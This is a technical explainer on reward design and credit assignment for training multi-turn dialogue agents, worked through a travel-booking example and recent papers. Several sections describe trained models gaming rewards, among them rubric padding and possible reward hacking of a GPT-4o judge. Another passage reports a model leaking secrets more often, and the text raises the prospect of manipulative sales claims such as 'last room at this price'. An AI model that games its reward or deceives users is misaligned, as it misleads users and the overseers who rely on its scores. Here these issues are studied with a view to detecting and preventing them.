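Training on the weighted sum raised coverage but cut appropriateness by more than half. In response to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria for the case. The flaw in the reward that caused this was detectable before training. When the researchers edited the untrained model's answers, mentioning a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

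Changing the weights or shortening the answers hardly helped, but combining the same criteria differently recovered about a third of the loss. Every trained version in the table still scored lower on appropriateness than the untrained model. A judge model produced these scores. The answers were single replies, so the size of the effect in a long conversation is unknown.

### Gates

A gate corrects the ranking in the booking example. In the group of four attempts, the curt success now has an advantage of +0.375, and the three failures have −0.125 each.

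The gate also removes information, because a polite failure and a rude one both earn zero. The assistant therefore learns nothing about courtesy from failed conversations, where travellers may need it most. If 10% of attempts produce a correct booking, 43% of groups of eight contain no success and give GRPO no training signal. The gate has to count "no matching trip exists" as a success when it is true.

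*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes a compromise called ProRubric. A language model sorts the criteria into two to five groups, and a group earns its points only if the answer meets every criterion in it. Each group also has a failure condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels its points. For the trip, one group could cover the flight, the hotel and the matching dates, another prices and cancellation rules, and a third courtesy.

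If the criteria in a group are independent, improving one raises the expected reward in proportion to the chance that the others are all met. With two other criteria, that chance is 25% if each is met half the time and 81% if each is met 90% of the time. The agent therefore gains little from meeting an easy criterion alone and most from meeting the last unmet criterion in a group.

ProRubric scored 35.0 for coverage and 36.8 for appropriateness. When the researchers put all the criteria into one group, appropriateness was about the same, but coverage fell to 33.5 and about two thirds of the GRPO groups had identical rewards. Giving partial credit within each group worked about as well as all-or-nothing scoring, with 35.1 for coverage and 36.3 for appropriateness. These results favour judging related criteria together, but not necessarily scoring every group as all-or-nothing. ProRubric still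 adds the points from different groups, so courtesy could offset a wrong booking if its group had too much weight.

In *PEARL*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a mathematics tutor with a simulated student. A judge model scores each finished dialogue on eight qualities: accuracy, not giving away the answer, completeness, managing the student's mental load, guiding by questions, encouraging reflection, adapting to the student, and emotional support. A gate sets all eight scores to zero if the tutoring is incomplete.

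This gate probably removed little information, because the tutor already scored 90 out of 100 for completeness before reinforcement learning began. A gate on correct bookings would hinder training more if the assistant rarely booked correctly at the start. A developer could start with partial credit and add the gate once the assistant books correctly most of the time.

Within each group of dialogues, PEARL subtracts each quality's average from its scores, divides by that quality's standard deviation, and then averages across the eight qualities. Without this scaling, a quality with scores between 0 and 1 would have far more influence than one with scores between 0.6 and 0.7. But dividing by the standard deviation can turn a trivial difference into a large one, so PEARL first rounds each score to 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, which removes many small differences.

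A designer who wants accuracy to count for more must apply the weight after this normalisation. Multiplying the accuracy scores by five beforehand has almost no effect, because their standard deviation grows by the same factor.

In PEARL's tests, normalising each quality separately raised the average score from 88.6 to 91.0 and the score for not giving away answers from 74.1 to 84.7. Rounding raised the average to 92.1. These scores come from the reward model used in training. A different judge model, on its own scale, gave the original model 69.1 and the model trained with the complete method 84.2. Teachers who didn't know which tutor was which preferred PEARL to the original model, with a preference rate of 66%, but they preferred GPT-5.1 to PEARL.

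Another option is to train on one kind of criterion at a time, such as completeness and then accuracy, instead of combining the scores. Lan, Xiong and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way reached a final HealthBench score of 0.716, compared with 0.690 when trained on a weighted sum. They attribute the improvement to the higher variance of the separate rewards, which was 0.16 to 0.20 among answers to the same question, compared with 0.10 for the summed reward.

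That explanation is incomplete, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which restores the scale of the differences. Summing the scores may do more harm by cancelling the differences out, as when an accurate but confusing answer ties with a clear but wrong one. Lan and colleagues also tested their models on the same kind of criteria they had trained on, and scores on such criteria can rise while answers become less appropriate.

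### Strict priorities and constraints

If correctness has strict priority over courtesy, courtesy only decides between equally correct conversations. In the booking example, giving the booking 6 points achieves this for finished conversations, because the five courtesies together are worth only 5.

PEARL uses a similar method to put quality ahead of brevity. A score rounded to 0.7 represents a band from 0.6 to 0.8, and the penalty for extra turns can lower it towards 0.6 but not below. If the penalty shrinks the part above 0.6 by 10% per extra turn, a dialogue with ten extra turns still scores about 0.63, which is above 0.5, the highest score available in the next band down. In training, the penalty cut the average dialogue from 15.0 rounds to 6.9. The average score rose slightly, although the score for guiding by questions fell from 93.3 to 88.6.

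Ranking individual conversations correctly doesn't protect the error rate. Suppose a chattier style earns one more courtesy point per conversation but reduces correct bookings from 90% to 80%, perhaps because travellers overlook the dates in longer messages. If a correct booking is worth 6 points, the average changes from 5.4 + 1 = 6.4 to 4.8 + 2 = 6.8, so training favours the chattier style. The gate allows the same trade, with an average that rises from 0.9 × 0.50 = 0.45 to 0.8 × 0.63 = 0.50. (Skalse and Abate's results rule out a general solution with a single fixed reward.)

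A constraint limits the error rate directly. The developer sets a maximum, say 5% wrong bookings, and subtracts a penalty from the reward for each wrong booking. After every batch of conversations, the training program raises the penalty if the error rate was above 5% and lowers it if the rate was below. If a correct booking earns 6 points, the chattier style raises the average reward by 0.4 points before the penalty but causes an extra error in one conversation out of ten, so it lowers the average once the penalty exceeds 4 points.

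This requires enough conversations to measure the error rate. In a batch of 100 with a true rate of 5%, the measured rate will often be 3% or 7%, so the program should average over several batches before it changes the penalty much.

### Choosing criteria, weights and judges

Sparrow's designers took their rules from research on the harms of language models and asked a lawyer about the rules on professional advice. They kept each rule short enough for a rater to understand on its own. Developers now often have a language model write the criteria. *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a prompt for generating 5 to 10 criteria for judging a chat reply, each clear enough for a non-expert to apply.

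A criterion that every attempt meets has no effect in GRPO, because it adds the same amount to every reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) discards such criteria. This leaves the judge fewer criteria to check, but it is risky for safety rules. Every attempt may already follow the rule "Never reveal the passport number", but the rule may still be needed if later training makes the assistant more talkative.

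Programs should check whatever they can. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, reports that combining checkable rewards with rubrics outperformed using either alone. For the trip, a program can compare the dates and prices, and a judge model can assess whether the assistant explained a cancelled flight kindly.

Judge models agree with people less often when the options being compared are close in quality. Chang and colleagues asked two experienced teachers to compare 300 pairs of tutoring dialogues. PEARL's reward model chose the same dialogue as the teachers in 82.0% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Agreement was 94.3% when one dialogue was clearly better, but 69.3% when the two were close. Close comparisons become more common as training makes an agent's attempts more alike, so the judge may be least reliable late in training.

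A rubric makes the judge's task easier. Gunjal and colleagues showed judge models pairs of medical answers, each with one answer that practitioners had approved and a deliberately altered version of it. Judges of every size picked the approved answer more often with a rubric than without one, and the smallest judges improved most. Another way to help the judge is to give it a reference answer. *Step-Audio-R1.5 Technical Report* (2026), which trains a model for spoken conversation, compares each of the model's replies with a reference reply to the same dialogue.

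Two capable judges can reach opposite conclusions. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two judge models, working without a rubric, compared science answers from the untrained model and the model trained on a weighted sum. One preferred the untrained model in 1% of pairs and the other in 90%. A developer who used only one judge would not have seen that the result depended on the judge. Agents can also learn to fool a judge, so a high score from the judge used in training is weak evidence of quality.

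### What a list leaves out

The main objection to rules and rubrics is that the people who write them can't foresee everything. Glaese and colleagues tested this by asking some raters to look for harm of any kind. At least 19 of their 566 dialogues contained harms that none of the specific rules covered. The medical rubrics had similar gaps. Adding an unnecessary high-risk test to an answer hardly changed its reward, because no criterion prohibited it.

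One approach is to write a new rubric for each conversation, or even for each turn. Huang, Han and colleagues (2026) did this for emotional support in *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*. Before each reply, a language model reads the conversation so far and writes criteria for three qualities: understanding the situation, acknowledging feelings, and helping the person move forward. It also sets their weights, which add up to 1. Acknowledging feelings may have most of the weight early in a distressing conversation, and practical help may gain weight later.

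The researchers trained this rubric writer on 2,800 pairs of replies in which people had chosen the better one. It received more reward when its criteria gave the preferred reply a higher score. The support model then generated several replies to the same conversation, and a judge scored them all with the same rubric.

Replacing the reward in an existing training method with these rubrics raised its score on EMPA, a test of empathy, from 26 to 96 with one judge model and from 19 to 38 with another. The higher scores came from a judge in the same model family as the one used in training. The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of changing the rubric at every turn, because the original method took its reward from a simulated user's emotions.

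A rubric written before the reply can reflect what the user has said, but it can't account for a new kind of mistake in the reply. The audio method mentioned above addresses this by revising its rubrics after the model has answered. For the travel assistant, a revision could add a criterion against inventing a baggage allowance after an attempt does so. But some requirements should stay outside the rubric writer's control. If it could set the weights for the whole task, it might give sympathy most of the weight for a traveller going to a funeral, and the assistant would then earn a high reward for offering condolences even if it booked the hotel for the wrong night.

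## Learning turn rewards from recorded conversations

Rules and rubrics depend on somebody writing down what a good conversation contains. A travel company with thousands of recorded calls could instead try to learn this by training a reward model on the recordings to score each turn. But recordings rarely come with scores for single turns. The company may know only that experienced staff handled the calls, that one call went better than another, or that a caller gave four stars at the end. Researchers have developed training methods for each kind of evidence.

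### Learning from what human agents did

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the problem of finding a reward function that would explain an expert's behaviour. This problem has too many solutions. For example, a reward of zero for everything makes the expert's behaviour optimal, along with every other behaviour.

Takanobu, Zhu and Huang (2019), in *Guided Dialog Policy Learning*, narrow the choice by assuming that people are exponentially more likely to have conversations with a higher return:

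p(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z

Here τ is a conversation, R(τ) is its return, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If one conversation's return is 2 higher than another's, it is e² (about 7.4) times as likely. A reward of zero everywhere now fits the recordings poorly, because it makes a sensible conversation no more likely than a random one.

Training repeats three steps:

1. The current policy talks to a user simulator.
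2. A reward estimator f compares the policy's turns with turns from recorded human conversations. An update raises its scores for the human turns and lowers its scores for the policy's.
3. The policy trains on the reward f(s, a) − log π(a|s), where π(a|s) is the probability that it gave to action a in state s. The second term is larger for unlikely actions, which discourages the policy from settling too early on one way of talking.

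The estimator scores abstract actions, such as "inform, restaurant, food, Italian", rather than sentences. It doesn't need conversation ratings or the user's stored goal.

Takanobu and colleagues tested the method on MultiWOZ with an agenda-based simulator. For comparison, they trained the same policy with the same algorithm on a hand-written reward of 80 for success, −40 for failure and −1 per turn.

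| Source of the reward | Success | Average turns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hand-written | 59.1% | 9.8 |
| Learned, with the total paid on the last turn | 76.4% | 7.5 |
| Learned, paid on every turn | 86.5% | 7.6 |
| No training: human agents in the recordings | 75.0% | 7.4 |

The gap between the hand-written and the learned reward was 27 points, and it was still 17 points when the learned reward came only at the end of the conversation. What the reward measured therefore seems to have mattered more than its timing. This may be because the learned reward, like Rojas-Barahona's predicted quality ratings, can give different failures different scores.

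The policy's lead over the human agents is less impressive than it looks. A conversation counted as a success only if the agent gave all the information the user had been instructed to ask for, and the volunteers playing the users probably forgot to ask for some of it. The human agents met 95.3% of the booking requirements, while the trained policy met 83.9%.

The learned reward also depended on a good simulator. When a neural network simulated the user, the success rate fell to 19.7% with the learned reward and 18.3% with the hand-written one. Takanobu and colleagues blame the network's unreasonable replies.

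This kind of reward measures how closely the assistant's behaviour resembles that of the recorded staff. If the staff always asked for the destination before the date, the estimator may treat the opposite order as a mistake. An assistant can also earn a high reward without mentioning cancellation rules if the staff often forgot to mention them.

#### Partial credit for an imperfect action

The estimator in this method changes whenever the policy does. In *Imperfect also Deserves Reward*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2021) object that the policy and the estimator are then each trained against something that keeps changing, so they train their reward model before the policy and keep it fixed. One network generates pairs of situations and actions, and others learn to distinguish these from pairs in the recordings. Training the reward model doesn't require a user simulator, but training the policy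 afterwards does.

They also judge an action at three levels: its *domain* (such as train or hotel), its *act* (such as informing or booking) and its *slot* (such as the day or the reference number). Let y_d, y_a and y_s be the estimated probabilities that each part came from a human agent. The three rewards are

R_d = y_d

R_a = y_a × σ(k(R_d + b))

R_s = y_s × σ(k(R_a + b))

where σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, and k and b control where and how steeply it rises. With k = 10 and b = −0.5, σ is about 0.98 when the reward from the level above is 0.9, and about 0.02 when it is 0.1. An action therefore earns little for its act if the domain is wrong, and little for its slot if the act is wrong.

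In the paper's example, a user asks about a train and the agent books one immediately, when it should have given the details first. Hou and colleagues use either R_s alone or the average of the three rewards. With invented probabilities, the results are:

| Action | y_d, y_a, y_s | R_s alone | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gives the train's details | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Books the train without asking | 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.34 |
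| Gives details of a hotel | 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

The average gives partial credit for choosing the right service, which helps a system early in training, when it rarely gets all three levels right. Hou and colleagues add the result to the usual reward for success and length, and report faster learning and better final performance.

The added reward can also change the task, because it isn't the difference in a potential function between successive states. The base reward subtracts 1 per turn. If a human-like turn adds 0.89, an extra turn lowers the total by only 0.11, which greatly weakens the incentive to keep dialogues short.

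### Learning from better and worse conversations

Human agents handle some conversations better than others, but a reward based on resemblance to their conversations treats them all as equally worth copying. In *Fantastic Rewards and How to Tame Them*, Feng, Yang and colleagues (2023) instead use rankings of conversations, looking for turn rewards that have a higher total in the better conversation.

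The usual way to do this compares two conversations at a time. If their turn rewards add up to J₁ and J₂, the model's probability that the first is better is

P = exp(J₁) / (exp(J₁) + exp(J₂))

If the rewards in two conversations sum to 3 and 2 respectively, the probability that the first is better is 73%. If the second was better, the update lowers the rewards in the first and raises those in the second.

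Comparisons between calls can still identify which turn matters, even though nobody labels individual turns. Suppose two calls are identical except that one agent records 4 September and the other records 14 September. The identical turns add the same amount to both reward totals and cancel, so the comparison depends only on the turns that differ. Real calls differ in many places, so it takes many comparisons to learn which differences matter. If the agents who got dates right happened to say "certainly" more often, the model might learn to reward "certainly".

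Feng and colleagues propose two methods, RewardMLE and RewardNet, that compare several conversations at once. RewardMLE uses only the order of the conversations' scores. If the learned turn rewards for three conversations sum to 3, 2 and 1, the model gives the first a 67% chance of being the best, and the second a 73% chance of beating the third. The probability of the whole order is the product of these, 49%, which training is meant to increase. RewardNet also uses the size of the differences between scores. If the conversations scored 100, 80 and 20, their target shares are 50%, 40% and 10%. RewardMLE may be safer when the scores are inaccurate, since it needs only the right order.

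The learned rewards then weight the imitation training, so the language model copies a recorded reply more strongly if its turn reward is high. Feng and colleagues also tried training the model directly to write replies that earn more reward. Their tests on MultiWOZ 2.0 used the Inform and Success measures from Du and colleagues' experiments.

| Training | Inform | Success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation with equal weights | 84.9 | 74.9 |
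| Weights learned from pairs | 91.4 | 82.8 |
| Weights learned from lists of three (RewardNet) | 92.8 | 84.3 |
| Weights learned from lists of five (RewardMLE) | 91.5 | 83.4 |
| RewardNet plus direct training on the reward | 92.6 | 84.3 |

Most of the improvement comes from weighting the replies rather than treating them equally. Using lists instead of pairs adds one or two points. Even with 20% of the training conversations, the new methods reached a Success score of about 79, higher than equal-weight imitation reached with all of them.

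A program ranked the conversations by adding the average of Inform and Success to BLEU, a measure of how closely the wording matches the recorded replies. The rewards were therefore fitted to the same measures that appear in the results. Human ratings provide some independent support. Ten people rated replies to 50 turns and gave the new method higher marks than two strong competitors, including the one that learned from pairs.

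Feng and colleagues set the discount factor to zero when they trained the model directly on the learned reward, because estimating later rewards made training unstable. Each reply is then judged only by the reward for its own turn, so it matters how the sum is divided among turns, although the rankings constrain only the sums.

### Splitting one score among the turns

If callers rate each conversation, a model can try to match the rating itself. Let R be the rating and r₁ to r_T the rewards that the model predicts for the T turns. *Return decomposition* trains the model to make the rewards add up to the rating, usually by minimising the squared error

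L = (R − (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T))²

averaged over all conversations. The derivative of this error with respect to any one turn reward is

∂L/∂r_t = −2(R − (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T))

The right-hand side is the same for every turn. If the sum of the predicted rewards is 3 too low, the error pushes each predicted reward up equally, including the one for "Good morning".

Suppose a caller gives 6 out of 10 to a conversation in which the assistant asks for the date, reads the details back, and offers a choice of seats. All these splits have an error of zero:

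| Asks for the date | Reads the details back | Offers seats | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| 10 | −6 | 2 | 6 |

The general solution is r₃ = 6 − r₁ − r₂, where r₁ and r₂ can take any values. If all three rewards start at zero and can change independently, the equal updates bring each reward to 2.

More conversations help when they contain the same turns in different combinations. Suppose a call without the seat offer scores 5, and a call without the reading back scores 2. Subtracting each score from 6 makes the seat offer worth 1 and the reading back worth 4, which leaves 1 for asking the date. Only the third split fits these scores.

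This calculation assumes that a turn is worth the same wherever it occurs, which is false for a hotel booking that has to match the flight. A model that takes the conversation so far as input can account for the flight, but then it is again ambiguous how to split the rating across turns. For example, the model can give a reward of 0 to every turn except the last, where it predicts the whole rating from the transcript. This split can fit every conversation perfectly, but it is the same sparse reward that the developer was trying to replace.

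The ambiguity is harmless if the policy learns from the undiscounted sum of all later rewards. Two splits that fit every possible conversation can differ only by moving reward between earlier and later turns, as a potential does, and this doesn't change which action is best. The ambiguity matters a great deal if the policy learns only from each turn's own reward. With the split 0, 0 and 6, the assistant earns nothing on its second turn whether or not it reads the details back. With 1, 4 and 1, it has a reason to read them back.

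### Facial expressions as a guide

*Improving Dialogue Agents by Decomposing One Global Explicit Annotation with Local Implicit* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024) uses training methods that rely on each turn's own reward, so it needs some evidence about how to divide the conversation's overall score among the turns. Its system, GELI, gets this evidence from the listener's facial expressions.

The data came from CANDOR, a collection of 1,656 recorded video conversations averaging 31 minutes. Afterwards, participants rated how positive or negative they had felt. An image classifier looked at the listener's face during each turn and gave 1 for a positive expression and 0 for anything else. The training loss combined the two sources:

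L = λ × (error in the sum) + (1 − λ) × (error in predicting the expression)

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets their relative weight. The reward model itself reads only text, so it must learn which kinds of remark tend to please a listener. Because a conversation could contain well over a hundred turns, Lee and colleagues estimated its sum from randomly sampled turns.

Without the faces, the rewards varied little from turn to turn and were almost unrelated to the listener's expression, as the equal derivatives would suggest. Adding the faces more than tripled the variance of the rewards, while the squared error in predicting the rating rose only from 172 to 177. (Always predicting the average rating would give an error of 245.)

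Lee and colleagues then used each reward to train LLaMA-2, a language model from Meta. Crowd workers read 100 sets of replies in each of three rounds and marked which models' replies met each criterion.

| Reward used in training | Positive | Would talk to again | Sensible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 26.7% | 28.0% | 80.3% |
| Rating alone | 16.3% | 11.3% | 69.0% |
| Facial expression alone | 25.3% | 26.0% | 90.0% |
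| Both (GELI) | 44.3% | 41.7% | 80.7% |

Training on the rating alone made the model worse than no training. Training on both the rating and the faces worked much better than training on either alone, which supports the idea that the faces helped to choose between splits.

However, Lee and colleagues trained each model only once, so part of the difference may be luck. The workers also judged written replies one at a time. They marked the real replies from the recordings as coming from a speaker they would talk to again in only 17.3% of cases, less often than the original model's replies, perhaps because transcribed speech full of "uh huh" reads badly. The study therefore doesn't show that GELI would hold a better half-hour conversation.

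A text-based booking service has no camera, but it can use other reactions, such as thanks, a repeated question or an abrupt end to the conversation. Any of these can mislead. For example, a traveller may be delighted that the hotel has a room, then discover only on arrival that the booking is for the wrong night.

### Asking a language model to divide the score

*Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback via Large Language Model Multimodal Reward* (2025) replaces the hand-built guide with a general language model, OpenAI's o3-mini. The model receives a CANDOR transcript and the final rating, with an instruction to divide the rating among one speaker's turns. Important turns can get positive or negative values. All values must add up to the rating, but only the prompt enforces this. A small reward model then learns to predict these values from text, and LLaMA-2 trains on its predictions.

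In a second version, the prompt also describes the listener's reactions in words, including pitch, gaze, nods and smiles. The two versions disagreed about the question "have you finished college?" in one conversation. It looked neutral or mildly friendly from the text alone, but got a clearly negative reward when the prompt included the listener's reactions.

| Reward used in training | Squared error in the sum | Positive | Would talk to again |
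| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | – | 22.0% | 16.3% |
| GELI | 176.9 | 25.7% | 23.3% |
| Language model, text only | 25.0 | 25.3% | 20.0% |
| Language model, text and reactions | 24.3 | 23.3% | 21.3% |

The language model's rewards added up to the rating far more accurately than GELI's, but people liked the resulting replies about equally well. A small error in the sum is therefore weak evidence that the rating was divided well among the turns, as the three-turn example would suggest. The new method's practical advantage is that nobody has to decide beforehand how a smile or a pause should affect the reward.

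In conversations about emotional support, raters judged 39.9% of replies from the version with reactions to come from a model they would talk to again, compared with 31.1% for GELI. But they found only 77.0% of that version's replies sensible, compared with 92.0% for the original model. The researchers again trained each model once. They also warn that small changes to the prompt can change the rewards significantly, so a developer should at least try several wordings on the same conversations and compare the resulting rewards.

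### Multiplying the outcome by each turn's importance

*SOTOPIA-RL* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) drops the requirement that turn rewards add up to the final score. It uses SOTOPIA, a set of role-plays in which two characters have private goals. In one, two campers have a single blanket on a cold night, and one has to persuade the other to share it. A judge model, GPT-4o, scores from 0 to 10 how far a character has achieved its goal.

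The method has five steps:

1. GPT-4o plays both characters in 100 scenarios, and a model with 7 billion parameters learns to imitate it.
2. GPT-4o rereads each finished conversation and rates how much each message contributed to the character's goal.
3. The reward for message t is r_t = G × A_t, where G is the goal score and A_t is the contribution, on a scale from 0 to 1.
4. A reward model learns to predict r_t from the conversation up to and including that message.
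5. The imitating model writes 16 versions of a message at a time, the reward model scores them, and GRPO makes the better ones more likely.

Yu and colleagues compared this *direct* attribution with three alternatives. Uniform attribution gives every message the same reward. Singular attribution gives the whole score to the most critical message. Scaled attribution divides the score in proportion to the contributions, so the rewards add up to G. The table shows the rewards each method would give three messages with contributions of 0, 1 and ⅓ in a conversation that scored 9, and the average goal score after training with that method. The tests used 14 difficult scenarios, with the imitation-trained model as the partner.

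| Training | Rewards in the example | Goal score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation alone | – | 6.76 |
| Uniform | 9, 9, 9 | 5.61 |
| Singular | 0, 9, 0 | 6.64 |
| Scaled | 0, 6.75, 2.25 | 6.74 |
| Direct | 0, 9, 3 | 7.21 |
| Direct, with three qualities | – | 7.81 |

Reinforcement learning with uniform, singular or scaled rewards did no better than imitation alone. Only direct attribution improved on it, by 0.45 points.

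Scaled attribution did poorly even though its rewards satisfy the sum requirement exactly. A likely problem is that each message's reward depends on how many other messages helped. If a conversation scores 9 and has one useful message, that message gets 9. If it has five equally useful messages, each gets 1.8, whereas direct attribution would give each of them 9. The reward model has to predict the scaled reward in the middle of a conversation, when the number of useful messages still to come is unknown.

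Direct attribution has its own weakness. The reward model can learn which messages help, but it cannot mark a message as harmful because the formula never gives a negative reward. If the travel assistant records the wrong date and the trip fails with a score of 0, all twenty messages earn 0. If the conversation scores 3 because the flight was right, the message with the wrong date still earns at least 0, as much as a harmless greeting.

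#### Adding relationship and knowledge

The best result in the table came from rating every message for three qualities: progress towards the goal, the relationship between the characters, and learning something new. Yu and colleagues rescale the rewards for each quality to run from 0 to 1 and then average them. The minimum and maximum have to come from many conversations, because every reward for the goal within a single conversation contains the same factor G. Rescaling within one conversation would cancel G and remove the outcome from the reward.

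Friendly messages seem to help a character get what it wants. Training on the relationship alone led to a goal score of 7.24, slightly above the 7.21 from training on the goal itself.

Yu and colleagues weight the qualities equally. Their results suggest that the choice of weights affects performance, although they say it has little effect. Doubling the weight of any one quality lowered the goal score from 7.81 to between 7.05 and 7.41. Adding believability as a fourth quality lowered it to 6.30, which is worse than imitation. The same three qualities and equal weights may not suit another task.

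#### The value of hindsight

The method depends on GPT-4o rating each message after the conversation is over. Training with these ratings led to a goal score of 7.81, compared with 6.69 when GPT-4o rated each message on the same three qualities but saw only the conversation up to that point.

It is often unclear whether an offer was good until the user replies. Suggesting a flight a day later may solve a traveller's problem or make them hang up, so a labeller can rate the suggestion better after reading the reply. The reward model's input doesn't include later turns, so it learns to predict the average rating of similar suggestions in similar situations, which is a forecast of how well they tend to work.

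When labelling conversations in hindsight, people and models may overrate whatever came before a success. Four people who labelled 20 conversations agreed fairly well with GPT-4o, with correlations from 0.64 to 0.77. Labels from different language models also had correlations above 0.7. The labels are reasonably consistent, but this doesn't show that they correctly identify which messages led to a deal.

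### What people thought of the trained model

GPT-4o wrote the example conversations, labelled the messages and judged the results, so a model could improve its score by learning what GPT-4o rates highly. Yu and colleagues therefore asked people to score some of the conversations too.

| Training | GPT-4o's goal score | People's goal score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier method (SOTOPIA-π) | 6.84 | 5.41 |
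| Direct, goal only | 7.21 | 5.80 |
| Direct, three qualities | 7.81 | 5.89 |

The two scores rose by almost the same amount, 0.37 and 0.39, when the goal-only reward replaced the earlier method. GPT-4o's score then rose by another 0.60 with the three-quality reward, while the human score rose by only 0.09.

Yu and colleagues conclude that their improvement does not come from reward hacking, because the three-quality model also did better with five different partners and five different judges. The four judges other than GPT-4o scored it 0.56 to 0.90 points higher than the goal-only model. This is good evidence against a trick that works only on GPT-4o, but language models may share preferences that people don't have. For example, they may prefer longer messages. The three-quality model wrote 77 words per message, compared with 52 for the goal-only model and 37 for the imitating model.

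They also report that GPT-4o's scores agreed best with people's scores for the three-quality model, with a correlation of 0.87. But the correlation would be the same if GPT-4o had scored every conversation a point too high, so it doesn't show whether GPT-4o was too generous.

The human sample had only 28 conversations per model, too few to tell whether the 0.09 difference reflects a real improvement. People's scores give some support for rewarding individual messages, but almost none for the extra benefit of rewarding three qualities. This evidence is also too weak to support the claim that no reward hacking took place.

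Secret-keeping, which was not part of the reward, got worse under the three-quality reward. SOTOPIA scores it from −10 for leaking a critical secret to 0 for leaking nothing. Across all 90 scenarios, the average was −0.09 for imitation, −0.06 for the goal-only reward and −0.61 for the three-quality reward. Doubling the weight on the goal lowered it to −1.31. These changes are small for a 20-message role-play, but a travel assistant that became more willing to share passport details would be unacceptable however well it scored on its goal, so a requirement like this needs its own rule or gate.

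Honesty also needs a safeguard. Yu and colleagues note that a negotiator might make a misleading claim to get a better result. Their formula would give such a claim a high reward because its contribution and goal score would both be high. A travel assistant might learn to say "This is the last room at this price" because callers who hear it tend to book. Their safety tests covered toxic language and moral questions, but they acknowledge that current tests may miss manipulation and deception.

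Even an honest message can get undeserved credit. If callers who hear about free breakfast usually go on to book, a labeller may rate the breakfast offer highly even if those callers had already decided to book. A developer can't tell from recordings whether the offer made a difference, because each recording contains only one continuation. With a simulator, the developer can return to the same point, leave out the offer, and see whether the caller still books.

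## Measuring what each turn contributed to the outcome

During training, the assistant keeps having new conversations with simulated users, and the result of each conversation is known. Several methods from 2026 use these results to estimate how much each turn helped or hurt.

### What a turn's credit is

A turn's credit is the difference it made to the expected outcome. Suppose the assistant has reached some point in a conversation and sends message a. If R is the final reward, the credit of a compared with an alternative message a′ is

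credit = E[R | same point, then a] − E[R | same point, then a′]

where E is an average over everything that might happen afterwards. The "same point" includes more than the transcript. It also covers what the traveller wants but hasn't said, and which seats the airline has left. As Zhang stresses in the survey of credit assignment, the number also depends on the choice of alternative, on how the assistant continues afterwards, and on the rule that scores the result.

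The alternative is often a message drawn at random from the assistant's current policy. The credit then measures how much better the message sent was than the assistant's usual behaviour at that point. The table shows a failed four-turn booking, with invented chances of success. It assumes that half the attempts in the GRPO group succeeded, that success earns 1 and failure 0, and that the traveller replies as expected.

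| Turn | Chance of success before | Chance of success after | Credit | GRPO's advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Asks for the dates | 50% | 60% | +0.1 | −0.5 |
| 2. Finds a flight and reads the details back | 60% | 80% | +0.2 | −0.5 |
| 3. Books the hotel for the wrong night | 80% | 10% | −0.7 | −0.5 |
| 4. Confirms without checking the dates | 10% | 0% | −0.1 | −0.5 |

GRPO gives every turn in a dialogue the same advantage, here a reward of 0 minus the group mean of 0.5, so the update discourages asking for the dates as strongly as booking the wrong night.

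On average, the final reward still moves the updates in the right direction. Asking for the dates raises the chance of success, so it appears more often in successful conversations. The updates come to favour it, but only after enough conversations to outweigh a lot of noise. Zhang estimates that with 100 turns, the signal for each action is roughly 100 times worse than in a single-turn task. Zhang makes a safer claim elsewhere in the survey, that no general rule links noise to length alone.

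The credit a turn receives depends on the alternative it is compared with. If booking the right night would have led to success 95% of the time, booking the wrong night lowers the chance of success by 0.85 rather than 0.7. If the assistant later learns to check the dates before confirming, the same mistake on turn 3 will lower the chance of success by much less.

The direct way to measure credit is to return to a point in the conversation, let the assistant continue from there several times, and average the results. VinePPO, one of the methods in Zhang's survey, does this for mathematical reasoning. For a booking conversation with twenty assistant turns, running eight continuations after every turn but the last would require about 1,520 extra assistant messages, and the simulated user would have to answer most of them. The methods below replace most or all of these continuations with a prediction.

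### Comparing two copies of a language model

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, start with two copies of the same language model. One stays frozen. Training changes the other so that it gives more probability to messages that lead to good results. Their method, ITPO, has four steps:

1. For each token in the assistant's messages, it divides the trained copy's probability by the frozen copy's, takes the logarithm, and multiplies by a constant β.
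2. It adds up these numbers over the whole conversation and converts the total into a predicted result between 0 and 1.
3. It adjusts the trained copy so that the prediction comes closer to the actual result.
4. It adds up the numbers within each turn, and the sum is that turn's reward.

With β = 1, a message gets a reward of log 2, about 0.69, if the trained copy assigns it twice the probability that the frozen copy does, and −0.69 if it assigns half. Nobody has to label individual turns. But as in return decomposition, training constrains only the total, so the split among turns is not guaranteed to be right.

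The scale of these rewards drifts during training, so Wang and colleagues also tested a normalised version. It turns the sums into shares that add up to 1, then multiplies each share by the final result. With the constants set to 1, if the trained copy gives four messages 2, 4, 1 and 1 times the probability that the frozen copy does, their shares are 25%, 50%, 12.5% and 12.5%.

Normalising brings back part of the original problem. When a booking fails with a result of 0, every turn earns 0, as in SOTOPIA-RL. The training algorithm then compares each turn with the same-numbered turn in other attempts, some of which succeeded, so asking for the dates still gets a negative advantage. Without normalisation, a good turn in a failed conversation can earn a positive reward.

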